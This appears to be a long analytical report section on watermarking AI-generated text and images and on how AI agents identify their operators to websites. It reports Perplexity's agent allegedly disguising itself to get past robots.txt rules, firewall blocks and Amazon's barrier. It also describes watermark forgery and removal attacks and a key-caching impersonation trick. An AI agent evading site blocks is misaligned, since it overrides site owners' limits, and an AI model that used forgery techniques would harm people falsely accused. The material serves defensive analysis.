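A developer can also try to detect forged marks, accepting that some people will make them. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) studied forgery methods that learn a watermark's pattern from marked texts. They found that all current methods of this kind leave traces in the forged text, and designed statistical tests that reliably detect these traces.

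Their tests would help a witness whose account somebody had altered in this way. But they cover only forgers who learn the pattern. They don't cover someone who changes a few words of a genuinely marked text to make it false, because the mark is real and there is no imitation to detect.

Milis and colleagues designed a test for forgeries made with a public detector. TextSeal marks a text by picking one of two secret keys at random for each token. The developer could publish a detector for one key and keep the other private. In genuine marked text, the evidence for the two keys is about equally strong. Forging a mark with the public detector strengthens the evidence for the public key but not for the private one, and the developer can test for this imbalance.

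The test, set to a target error rate of 0.1 per cent, wrongly flagged 0.17 per cent of about 6,000 unaltered marked texts as forgeries. It caught most of the successful forgeries by attackers who didn't know about it. Attackers who knew about the test and could see full scores did better, getting up to 45 per cent of their forgeries past both the private detector and the test. This is another reason to give the public only a yes or no rather than a score.

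Splitting the mark between two keys weakens the public detector. In the earlier one-round example, 60 per cent of the words in a marked text had a value of 1. If only half the words carry the public key's mark, that share falls to 55 per cent under the public key, and the public detector needs about four times as much text for the same confidence. In the 700-word account of the fire, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would find an unsplit mark almost every time, but the public half of a split mark only about six times in ten.

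The test also can't be run by someone who has only the public detector. That detector still gives a positive result for a forged text, and only the developer, or a partner with both keys, can see that the mark is forged. A newspaper or school would need to ask one of them to run the test before acting on a result that could seriously harm someone. Developers would also need to offer the test to the person accused, because the accuser may have no reason to ask for it.

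### Marks that anyone can check but only the developer can make

Signed metadata avoids forgery because the key that checks a signature cannot make one, and checking signatures repeatedly doesn't help an adversary produce a valid one. A public checker therefore needs no rate limit for security, and people can run it on their own computers. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) sets the same standard for a public watermark, which should contain no secret information so that unlimited access does no harm.

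The checker doesn't help with removal either, because anyone can strip the note without it.

Researchers have tried to make a signature harder to lose by putting it into the content itself. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) did this for text in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, using a technique called rejection sampling. Roughly, the software generates a short piece of text, keeps it if it happens to encode the next part of the signature, and otherwise tries again. Anyone with the public key can then read the signature from the text and check it. The researchers prove that only the holder of the private key can produce the mark, and that people without the public key cannot tell marked text from unmarked text.

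A signature takes up a lot of text, however. One common type is 512 bits long. If every three words could carry one bit, it would take about 1,500 words, more than twice the length of the witness's account. A few wrong bits also make the signature invalid. Fairoze and colleagues add error correction, which helps where the model has little choice of words. Milis and colleagues still describe the method as weak against editing, because detection needs an unbroken stretch of the text to survive.

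Images have more room. The 2025 paper by Fairoze and colleagues describes a design that would be hard both to forge and to remove by accident:

1. The software computes a short description of what the picture looks like and signs it with the private key.
2. It hides the description and the signature in the picture with an ordinary image watermark.
3. A checker reads them out, verifies the signature with the public key and compares the description with the picture.

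If a forger moved the hidden data to another picture, the description would no longer fit. But an attacker can easily fool the programs that compute these descriptions, making two very different pictures produce matching ones. The researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, concluded that the design was impractical without a major advance in neural networks, though they found that better models resisted such attacks somewhat better. By October 2026, according to Milis and colleagues, there was still no cryptographic watermark that was robust, fast and publicly checkable.

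Theorists have made more progress. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) studies codes whose output looks random to outsiders but can still be recognised by a decoder after some errors. A watermark can use such a code to supply the random choices a model makes as it writes. The paper proves that one existing code withstands adversaries who choose their changes after seeing earlier marked outputs. It also constructs codes that stay secure when the adversary can query the decoder, which acts as the detector. The proofs assume that a mathematical problem called learning parity with noise is hard to solve.

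*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) draws on these results and describes codes that tolerate errors in up to almost a quarter of their bits. This should be enough to withstand light editing. A complete rewrite would change much more, so even a perfect version of such a watermark would not stop someone who uses a second model to rewrite the text. It could still protect innocent people from forgery, which is the more serious danger of an open detector.

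*DHMark* (2026), which proposes another public-key watermark, distinguishes public detection from public verifiability. Public detection means that anyone can run the check. Public verifiability also requires that only an authorised party can create a valid mark. Publishing an ordinary watermark's secret key would allow public detection but rule out public verifiability, because anyone could then create valid marks.

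*DHMark* also mentions a method for developers that keep their detector private. The developer runs the detector and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the correct procedure without revealing the key. A student could be sure that the company hadn't made up the result. She would still need the company's permission to get a result, and an adversary with access would learn as much from the detector's answers as they would without the proof.

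### Conflicting demands in the EU Code

Because detectors can help attackers, the Code encourages signatories to use rate limits, and requires good cybersecurity practice wherever uncontrolled access could weaken the marks or detectors. But it also requires signatories to give regulators, the media, schools, researchers and several other groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". These groups include thousands of organisations, and an attacker could get the same access with the cooperation or stolen password of any one of them.

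The Code also allows signatories to provide a detector as a program that people run on their own computers. This lets the editor check an unpublished story without sending it outside the newsroom. But the developer cannot limit the number of checks, see suspicious patterns of use or withdraw access from anyone who misuses the program. A program that detects an ordinary watermark also has to contain the secret key or something equivalent, which a skilled user might extract and use to forge marks. Gowal and colleagues warn that releasing one of several similar watermark models can also make the unreleased ones easier to attack.

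A developer can avoid this second problem by offering only a cloud service, since downloads are optional, but it cannot avoid the first, because unlimited access for the listed groups is mandatory and rate limits are only a recommendation. It could allow unlimited submissions and intervene only when a user submits many versions of the same text. But to detect this, it would have to keep earlier submissions, which it is supposed to delete under the Code.

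The verified organisations could keep the records themselves. A university could log which member of staff checked which text, investigate unusual patterns and answer to the developer for any misuse. The developer would see only the number of checks and would keep no copies of students' essays. Large universities and broadcasters could manage this, but a two-person fact-checking group might struggle and would need simpler rules.

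### The case for openness

Most people who receive machine-made text are not dealing with an adversary. Milis and colleagues give the example of someone who gets an email and wonders whether another person's AI agent wrote it. The sender may have no reason to hide this, so the mark is probably still there. But the recipient has no relationship with the developer and no claim to verified access. Email programs and other companies' tools could also build in the check if developers published part of their detectors.

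Openness also lets outsiders test developers' claims about their detectors. When Dao and colleagues tested seven text watermarks and three image watermarks, they found that many wrongly flagged far more than the advertised 1 per cent of unwatermarked content. The false positive rate could exceed 40 per cent in the worst cases, which involved program code and screenshots of web pages.

They identify two causes. The first is that many guarantees hold only on average over all possible secret keys, while a developer normally uses one. If nine keys out of ten never flagged human work and the tenth flagged 10 per cent of it, the average would be 1 per cent, but a developer with the tenth key would flag ten times as much human work as it had promised. The second is that some developers set the detection threshold using a sample of unmarked content, and that threshold may be wrong for other kinds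 of content. When Dao and colleagues calibrated SynthID's trained text detector this way and ran it on Python code, it exceeded the advertised false-positive rate with every key they tried.

Dao and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's text detector from a technical report because the real one was not public. The rebuilt detector's false positive rate averaged close to 1 per cent, but it was much higher with some keys. Only a test of the real detector can show whether OpenAI drew a key with a low rate. A service that answers only yes or no would be enough for this, as long as researchers could submit thousands of human-written texts.

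Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold for watermarks whose guarantees hold on average over keys. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1 per cent with a single key, a developer might flag a text only if chance would produce a result that strong at most once in 40,000 cases, rather than once in 100. This would protect innocent writers and make accidental forgeries rarer, but it would also make marks easier to remove. The correction doesn't work for SynthID's trained detector, whose threshold comes from a sample.

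Without a detector, outsiders can struggle to establish even that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for the watermark that Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 has. He asked the model to choose between four words after different strings of digits, because a watermark would make the choice depend on the text just before it. A published version of this test detected nothing in any of ten set-ups. A redesigned version, using about 5,000 answers from Fable, detected a clear effect that was absent in two other Claude models.

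The result was still inconclusive by the rules he had fixed in advance, because Fable refused many requests and refused some strings of digits more often than others. An unmarked model from another company had also shown an equally large effect in a separate check. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them began to show a similar effect, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. With access to Anthropic's detector, he could have submitted a few long answers and compared the results with those for human-written text.

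Developers can disclose some details of their watermarks without weakening security. Nemecek and colleagues want them to disclose how strongly they mark text and whether they switch the mark off where the model has little choice of words, as in program code. This would reveal nothing about the secret key, and the removal methods that work don't use this information. They also ask developers to release pairs of answers from the same model, with and without the watermark, so that outsiders can check whether it affects quality. A company could publish both while keeping its detector closed, and a school could then see which kinds of student work the detector is unlikely to recognise.

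## How can an AI agent prove to a website who operates it?

The owner of the online shop can judge a visit only by what arrives with each request, because a visit leaves no text or picture to put through a detector. Most of what arrives is easy to fake, so an agent operator that wants the shop to recognise its visits has to send something that an impostor cannot copy.

### Names, addresses and shared secrets

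Google-Agent is the program that browses the web when someone gives a task to an AI agent on Google's servers. According to TollBit (2026), a company that tracks AI traffic, a website can recognise Google-Agent in three older ways: by its own user-agent string, by the network addresses Google publishes for it, and by the names of those addresses, which follow a fixed pattern.

The string proves little by itself, since anyone can copy it. The address list is better evidence, because few impostors can send requests from Google's addresses. But the shop has to keep its copy of the list current, and a rented machine's address may go to another customer next week. Meunier and Major point out that buying a block of addresses is slow and expensive, and that the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

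To check the name, the shop does a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the name listed for the visitor's address in the internet's directory of names. If that name ends in the operator's domain, the shop looks it up to check that it leads back to the same address. The shop needs this second lookup because whoever controls an address can give it any name. Crawlbase (2026), which sells web-crawling services, notes that the method infers identity from ownership of the network, so it fails when operators rent or reassign addresses.

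An operator could instead give the shop a secret, usually called an API key, and send it with every request. This suits two companies that have a contract. An agent that might visit any site would need either a separate secret for each site or one secret shared with thousands of them. Any site that knew the shared secret could use it to impersonate the agent at the others.

### Signing a request

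Digital signatures avoid this problem because a site can check them without holding a secret. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a way for agents to use them, called Web Bot Auth. In *WG Action*, its announcement of the working group, the IETF says the purpose is to let automated visitors show that they belong to a particular company or product.

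Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, proposed the method in May 2025. The IETF approved the group's charter that October, and the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. The draft is not yet a standard, and its details may change. The explainer *web-bot-auth* gives April 2026 as the group's deadline for submitting finished specifications, so the group is late. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, so both companies are helping to write rules for a system they already use.

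The method has six steps:

1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on its own domain.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software picks out certain parts of the request, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and signs all of this with the private key.
3. The software adds three header fields to the request. They contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the operator's directory.
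4. The shop's server fetches the directory, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and finds the right public key.
5. The server checks that the signature fits the request and has not expired.
6. The shop decides whether to serve the page, slow the visitor down or refuse.

A signed request for a page of running shoes might look like this, with the long codes shortened:

```
GET /running-shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
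User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh) ... Chrome/138.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Signature-Agent: op="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: op=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="op");created=1796083200;
    expires=1796083260;keyid="Zk3v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: op=:q81T...==:
```

| Part | What it tells the shop |
|---|---|
| GET and Host | The visitor wants the page "/running-shoes" from this shop |
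| User-Agent | The browser the agent is using or imitating |
| Signature-Agent | Where to find the operator's keys; "op" is a label that ties the three signature fields together |
| The list in brackets | The signature covers the action (GET), the site's name, the page and the address of the keys |
| created and expires | Times in seconds since the start of 1970, here midnight (UTC) on 1 December 2026 and one minute later |
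| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, which picks it out from others in the directory |
| tag | The signature's purpose, so that a signature made for another system does not count |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The programmer Simon Willison recorded a real request of this kind when he sent ChatGPT's agent to a test page on his website (*ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, 2025). He first suspected dishonesty because the user-agent string matched an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Then he found the three signature fields, which pointed to OpenAI's keys.

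A site can write its own checking software, as the ticket seller SeatGeek did for ChatGPT's agent. SeatGeek's engineers list several mistakes that make the check go wrong, such as including the search terms after a page's address or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. Most small shops will leave the checking to the company that hosts or protects their site.

A more dangerous mistake is for the checking software to store public keys without recording the address each came from. An impostor can then publish a key on its own domain and visit the site once under its own identity, so that the software saves the key. Next, it sends a request that gives OpenAI's address but is signed with the impostor's key. The software finds a matching key and attributes the visit to OpenAI, which has no way to notice. Meunier and Major therefore require software to store each key together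 with its source address.

The check can also be inconclusive, for instance if the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified" and advise sites to treat it neither as genuine nor as a forgery. If sites treated these requests as forgeries, a fault at one operator would make all its agents look like impostors.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A signature is a string of characters, so someone who sees one could copy it into their own request. This is called a replay. In the example, a copied signature can do limited damage because it stops working after a minute. The thief can't change the expiry time, which is part of what the operator signed. The signature also covers the action and the page, so the copy only works for looking at running shoes.

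The draft permits much weaker signatures. A signature has to cover only the site's name and the address of the operator's keys, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Anyone who copied such a signature could use it for up to a day to request any page in the shop or submit an order. Even a signature that covers the page does not cover the contents of a form unless the operator also signs a hash of them.

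Few outsiders can copy a signature, because web traffic is normally encrypted. Meunier (2025) accepted in a mailing-list discussion that encryption lowers the risk of impersonation. The most likely thief is a company that handles the shop's traffic, or somebody who has broken into its logs. A dishonest shop that receives a signature can't use it to visit a competitor, because the signature names the shop's own site.

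An operator can add a nonce, a number that should appear only once, to each signature, and a site that remembers nonces can reject any repeat. Remembering them is a burden for a busy site, and the draft lets each site choose whether to do it. *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare does not check nonces and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. The signature Willison recorded included a nonce but was valid for an hour, so a site that ignored the nonce would have accepted copies for that long.

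A stolen private key is much worse, because the thief can make new signatures with new expiry times. The protocol has no way to revoke a key. The operator can remove it from the directory, but a site that has already saved the directory will keep accepting the key until it fetches a new copy. In Meunier and Major's example, sites may keep their copy for a day. If the operator discovered the theft at noon and removed the key at once, a shop that had fetched the directory at 11.59 could be fooled until 11.59 the next morning. Operators can shorten this period by telling sites to refresh more often, but this increases traffic to the directory.

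### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender controls a key published at a certain address. If that address is on OpenAI's domain and nobody has stolen the key, the website can reasonably conclude that the request came through OpenAI's systems. The signature doesn't show which model chose the page, which customer gave the instruction, or whether that customer allowed the agent to spend money.

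A valid signature links an agent to a domain, but the website still has to know which company owns that domain. Anyone can register a domain that resembles a well-known company's, publish a key there and sign requests correctly. The system is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them, so it doesn't stop a blocked operator from starting again under a new domain.

A company that signs for its customers' agents identifies only itself to the shop. If the start-up that runs the shopping agent used a hosted browser that signed with the host's key, the shop would have to ask the host which customer was responsible. With Lightpanda, a browser for agents, users sign with their own keys, so the start-up could sign for itself and receive the shop's complaint directly.

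Cloudflare's public entry for OpenAI's agent, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, lists its access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. One key may therefore sign requests from a shopper comparing prices, a competitor copying the whole catalogue and a fraudster testing stolen cards. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) compares the signature to the padlock in a browser, which shows that the connection goes to the named site but not that the site is honest. The comparison is sound, although Prosopo sells bot detection and benefits if shops still feel they need it.

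Correctly identifying a visitor doesn't establish why it came, as Willison's experiment shows. Shortly after ChatGPT's agent visited his unpublished test pages, the search crawlers of Microsoft and Yandex requested them too. He confirmed the identity of both, one with Microsoft's address checker and the other with a reverse DNS lookup, but wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was leaking URLs to search engines. A Cloudflare setting on his own site had alerted the crawlers.

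A site can learn even less from a missing signature. The visitor may be a person, an agent whose operator doesn't sign, or an agent that is hiding. Meunier and Major warn sites not to infer any of these from the missing signature alone.

### Why anyone can be allowed to check

Signed requests are as safe to check in public as signed metadata, because in both cases repeated checks don't help anyone produce a valid signature. A signature with one wrong character fails just as a random one does, so forgers can't improve an attempt step by step the way they can with some watermark detectors.

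An operator can keep its agent anonymous by leaving out the three fields. Signed requests only have to stop others from impersonating operators that want to be recognised, so they don't need to resist removal as a watermark is supposed to.

An operator therefore has no security reason to limit who may check, and the verified access that the EU's code allows for text detectors would serve no purpose here. The remaining risk is to the website, because the visitor chooses the address from which the shop's server fetches the keys. An attacker could direct the server to a private machine inside the shop's network or to an enormous file. Meunier and Major advise sites to block internal addresses and limit the size and duration of each download.

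### Adding the user and the permission

The shop can block an operator whose agents misbehave, but this also turns away every honest shopper who uses the same agent. Cloudflare now offers its customers a narrower option, the Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user's account. A site can use it to act against one abusive user without affecting the operator's other users (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The code resembles the agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it identifies a user's account rather than a single session.

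Neither a name nor a code shows what the user allowed the agent to do. To show this, engineers usually start from OAuth, a standard that lets one app use your account in another. The user approves the request, and the app receives a token, a piece of data that grants limited access. NHIMG, a site about software identities, explains that this is not enough for agents because the token can make the agent look identical to the user in the records. Nobody can then tell which of them placed an order.

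A delegated credential would name the agent separately and state the limits of its permission. A customer might allow an agent to spend up to €120 on running shoes before Friday, and the shop would check the amount, the goods and the date before accepting the order. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends three checks:

- who sent the request
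- whether the permission covers this exact action and is still valid
- whether the action is within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the person.

The third check also protects a service when an agent arrives with no credentials or somebody has hijacked an agent with valid ones.

The permission does not have to include the customer's name. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can confirm that an agent has authority to act without knowing who granted it. This is harder when an agent hands part of its task to another agent. The shop may then need to know whether the permission extends to the helper, which the signature on the helper's request does not show. Web Bot Auth lets two programs sign the same request, for instance an agent and the remote browser it uses. The signatures show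 that the browser passed on the agent's request, but not that the agent had allowed it to.

Payment companies have a more specific need, because someone has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in 2025, builds on the same kind of signed request and adds information that helps a merchant recognise the shopper and take payment. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy. Both would help a shop handle a disputed order, but they offer little help with an agent that reads several thousand price pages and buys nothing.

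A website that charges for each page might need to know who operates an agent. Crawlbase argues that a site can charge a visitor only if it knows who is asking. But Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that in August Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in which identity is optional. An agent that pays in advance covers the cost of its visit regardless of who operates it, so the website would need to identify the operator only for problems that payment doesn't solve, such as fraud.

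Other proposals would give the shop information about the operator or a record of what happened:

- IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator publishes its identity, its purpose and the rate of requests to expect.
- IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) would link records from different companies, so that an investigator could follow an action back to the user's instruction.
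- In a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, engineers presented a standard for agent identity and delegation called MCPI, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

None of these is an agreed standard. According to the history of Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the IETF turned down a request for a meeting on tracing agents' actions in July 2026. Flanagan did attend a session on the subject in November. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take its ideas on delegation to the standards bodies, but Rijo found that it had not named the members. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun another standard, for communication between agents and businesses, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026). A small shop would be unwise to build for any one of these yet, but it can already check operators'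 signatures, set spending limits and ask for confirmation.

### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies now sign at least some of their agents' requests:

| Company | Agent | How much it signs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work | Outbound requests |
| Google | Google-Agent | A subset, as an experiment |
| Meta | Muse, its personal assistant, and the crawler Meta-WebIndexer | A small number, growing since about 12 October 2026 |
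| Amazon | AgentCore Browser, which customers use to run their own agents | Every request, if the option is on |

The entries for OpenAI, Google and Amazon come from the companies' own documentation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check the agent's signatures automatically. Akamai and Cloudflare carry and filter traffic for websites, HUMAN sells bot detection and Vercel hosts sites. A shop on Vercel can let the agent in without changing anything, but one that uses any of the others may have to choose a setting.

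Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells websites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings, because many genuine requests have no signature. To avoid delay, it suggests that a site can send the page immediately, check the signature afterwards and apply any penalty to the visitor's later requests. This would suit the shop's price pages but not its checkout, where a wrong decision is harder to undo.

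AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presents signing as a way for its customers' agents to get past defences that can't distinguish them from malicious bots. Meta has not announced that it uses signatures. They became known when Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed them in traffic, and Rijo found that Meta's public documentation still described only checks by IP address.

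None of these sources gives the share of agent traffic that is signed. Segura wrote of "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, and Google's "subset" could be almost any size. Meunier and Major state that most web requests carry no signature, but those requests include ordinary visits by people. The shop should therefore expect to recognise some visits from a few large operators and not to learn who operates the other agents.

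Some agents will probably never sign in this way. Loosemore points out that an agent working inside the customer's own browser, after the customer has logged in, may be indistinguishable from the customer. Scrapers that expect websites to refuse them have no reason to sign. A technical standard can't force agents to identify themselves, and whether the law should is a separate question.

An operator that signs its agent's requests may still go unrecognised. Before Cloudflare treats an operator's requests as verified, the operator must submit the address of its key directory through a form and be approved. Agent Community, a group that promotes open systems for agents, objects that Cloudflare also requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes operators from the list if their agents become inactive. Crawlbase argues that, in practice, only well-known companies can use the signed route. Crawlbase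 sells a way around websites' defences, so it gains from this view, but its worry is reasonable. It estimates that Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, so a start-up that Cloudflare doesn't recognise could be blocked by many online shops even if its signatures are valid.

A website may also refuse an agent it recognises. ClawBeat reports that Amazon deliberately blocks Meta's Muse from its shop, while Walmart, a partner of Meta's, has accidentally stopped agents with tests that check whether visitors are human. Signatures could fix Walmart's problem, but they would only make Amazon's blocking more precise.

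### Linking one person's visits

If a million people use the same agent and the operator signs all their requests with the same key, a shop learns very little about any one of them from the signature. If a programmer signs with her own key, published on her own domain, every site she visits receives the same address, and sites that compared their logs could reconstruct her browsing. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys that belong to a particular person, and against long-lived identifiers in general. Their advice favours large operators, since a user is harder to pick out among a million customers than among twelve.

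Codes for individual users create the same risk even with a large operator. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions would reveal much more than a list of the airline sites they visited. If every service received the same code for this person, an airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site could combine their records to connect the trip, the medical condition and the job search.

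An operator can prevent sites from matching their records of the same user by giving each site a different code for that user, computed from the account, the site's name and a secret. A shop would recognise a returning visitor and could block an abusive one, but its code would not match an airline's code for the same person. The operator would still know about every visit.

Anonymous credentials go further, because even the shop can't connect two visits by the same person. They rely on a way of signing something without seeing it. In one version, an issuer, which could be the agent's operator, publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33:

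1. The user's software picks a random token, say 5, and a random disguise, say 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs by raising 7 to its secret power: 7⁷ leaves 28.
3. The software removes the disguise: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. It now has a signature, 14, on the token 5.
4. The shop checks the signature with the public numbers: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

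The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the shop sees only 5 and 14. A different token with another disguise could also have produced the 7, so the issuer and the shop can't match their records even if they cooperate. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, which make the secret power infeasible to work out.

An issuer could give each user 50 tokens a day, and the shop could require one token per page. Nobody could request more than 50 pages a day, and the shop would not learn who requested what. It would only have to remember which tokens it had accepted. Plushcap's *Anonymous credentials* summarises a Cloudflare proposal, by Meunier and others, to limit agents' requests along these lines. Apple's Private Access Tokens already use a related method to vouch for a visitor without revealing who it is. The agent loses this anonymity if it logs in to an account or the site recognises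 it by a cookie.

Anonymity also means that if one user spends all 50 tokens on filling baskets and abandoning them, the shop can't tell that one person did it or refuse that person the next day. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's view that a system for limiting requests can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

The shop can make different choices for different pages. Anonymous tokens would be enough for looking at prices, where the main danger is too many requests. At the checkout, the customer has to give a name and delivery address anyway, so a credential that identifies the agent's user would reveal little more to the shop.

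## Must an agent acting for a user identify itself to websites?

An operator can choose whether to sign its agent's requests so that websites can recognise the agent. Two disputes since August 2025 have tested whether operators should have that choice. Both involve Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a web browser called Comet. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising the search engine to get past websites' blocks, and Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet.

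### Cloudflare's accusation

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. Visitors can ignore the file, so the owner may also use a firewall to block them by name or address. Some of Cloudflare's customers took both steps against Perplexity's two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, and complained that Perplexity was still getting their content.

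In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe a test in which Cloudflare set up several websites on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. The sites' robots.txt files barred all automated visitors, and their firewalls blocked both of Perplexity's programs. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' contents when Cloudflare asked about them.

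Cloudflare observed that after a firewall blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million disguised ones, across tens of thousands of domains. When it blocked the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic for its customers.

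Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025), published the next day, argues that the company's search engine is not a crawler. A crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them, while Perplexity's program fetches a page to answer a question a person has just asked, and neither stores the page nor trains on it. Perplexity adds that Google's programs also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt in such cases.

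Perplexity also denied disguising its traffic. It said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5 per cent of the disguised traffic.

If Perplexity is right, Cloudflare's estimate of the volume was badly wrong, but that wouldn't explain how Perplexity could answer questions about the test sites, which hardly anyone else knew existed and which had blocked both of its declared programs. The test is good evidence that Perplexity had some undeclared way to reach pages that had refused it, though it is poor evidence of how often Perplexity did so. Both companies had something to gain, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity needs the pages. Web Bot Auth allows both the agent and the rented browser to sign requests, which could have shown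 whose requests these were.

### Amazon's lawsuit

Perplexity's browser Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional AI assistant. If a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, a website has trouble noticing the assistant because its requests come from the user's home IP address and carry Chrome's user-agent string. Comet sends that string because it uses Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome.

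Amazon's terms require any agent to identify itself in that string and to answer truthfully when asked on a page whether it is human, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. The terms also confine agents to the public parts of the site, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes, so agents may not enter customers' accounts.

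Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get round it within 24 hours. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's user-agent string.

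In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Perplexity replied that customers' passwords stay on their own devices and that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

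In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. It also accepted that Amazon had spent far more than the $5,000 minimum loss the law requires, partly on staff time to detect and block Comet. An appeals court suspended the order within days and cancelled it on 4 August.

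The appeal turned on the word "accesses". Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the court's opinion, reasons as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool and can't be the one who does it.
2. To access a computer is to enter it.
3. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the customer's computer and never directly with Amazon's.
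4. It is therefore the customer who enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

The court added that judges must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation might make its own customers accomplices.

Smith calls the missing user-agent string the core of the dispute, but the court did not decide whether Comet had to send one, whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether Amazon could win a claim in tort (the law of civil wrongs). It said that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service, and that the answer might change if Perplexity had more control over the assistant.

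The reasoning depends heavily on where the software runs. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Google-Agent run on their operators' machines, which contact the website directly, so their operators could not rely on the third step. The agents easiest for a website to recognise may therefore have less protection under this ruling than Comet, which is among the hardest to recognise.

In September the appeals court turned down a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's,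 the August ruling would not cover those visits.

### The case for a duty

Amazon and Cloudflare both argue roughly like this:

1. A website may set terms for automated visitors, and may refuse them.
2. It can't apply those terms to visitors it doesn't recognise.
3. It bears the cost of the load and fraud they cause.
4. An operator that sends automated visitors should therefore identify them.

The appeals court's comment on terms of service supports the first step, although terms normally bind only the people who accepted them. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, but the company that made their browser may not have.

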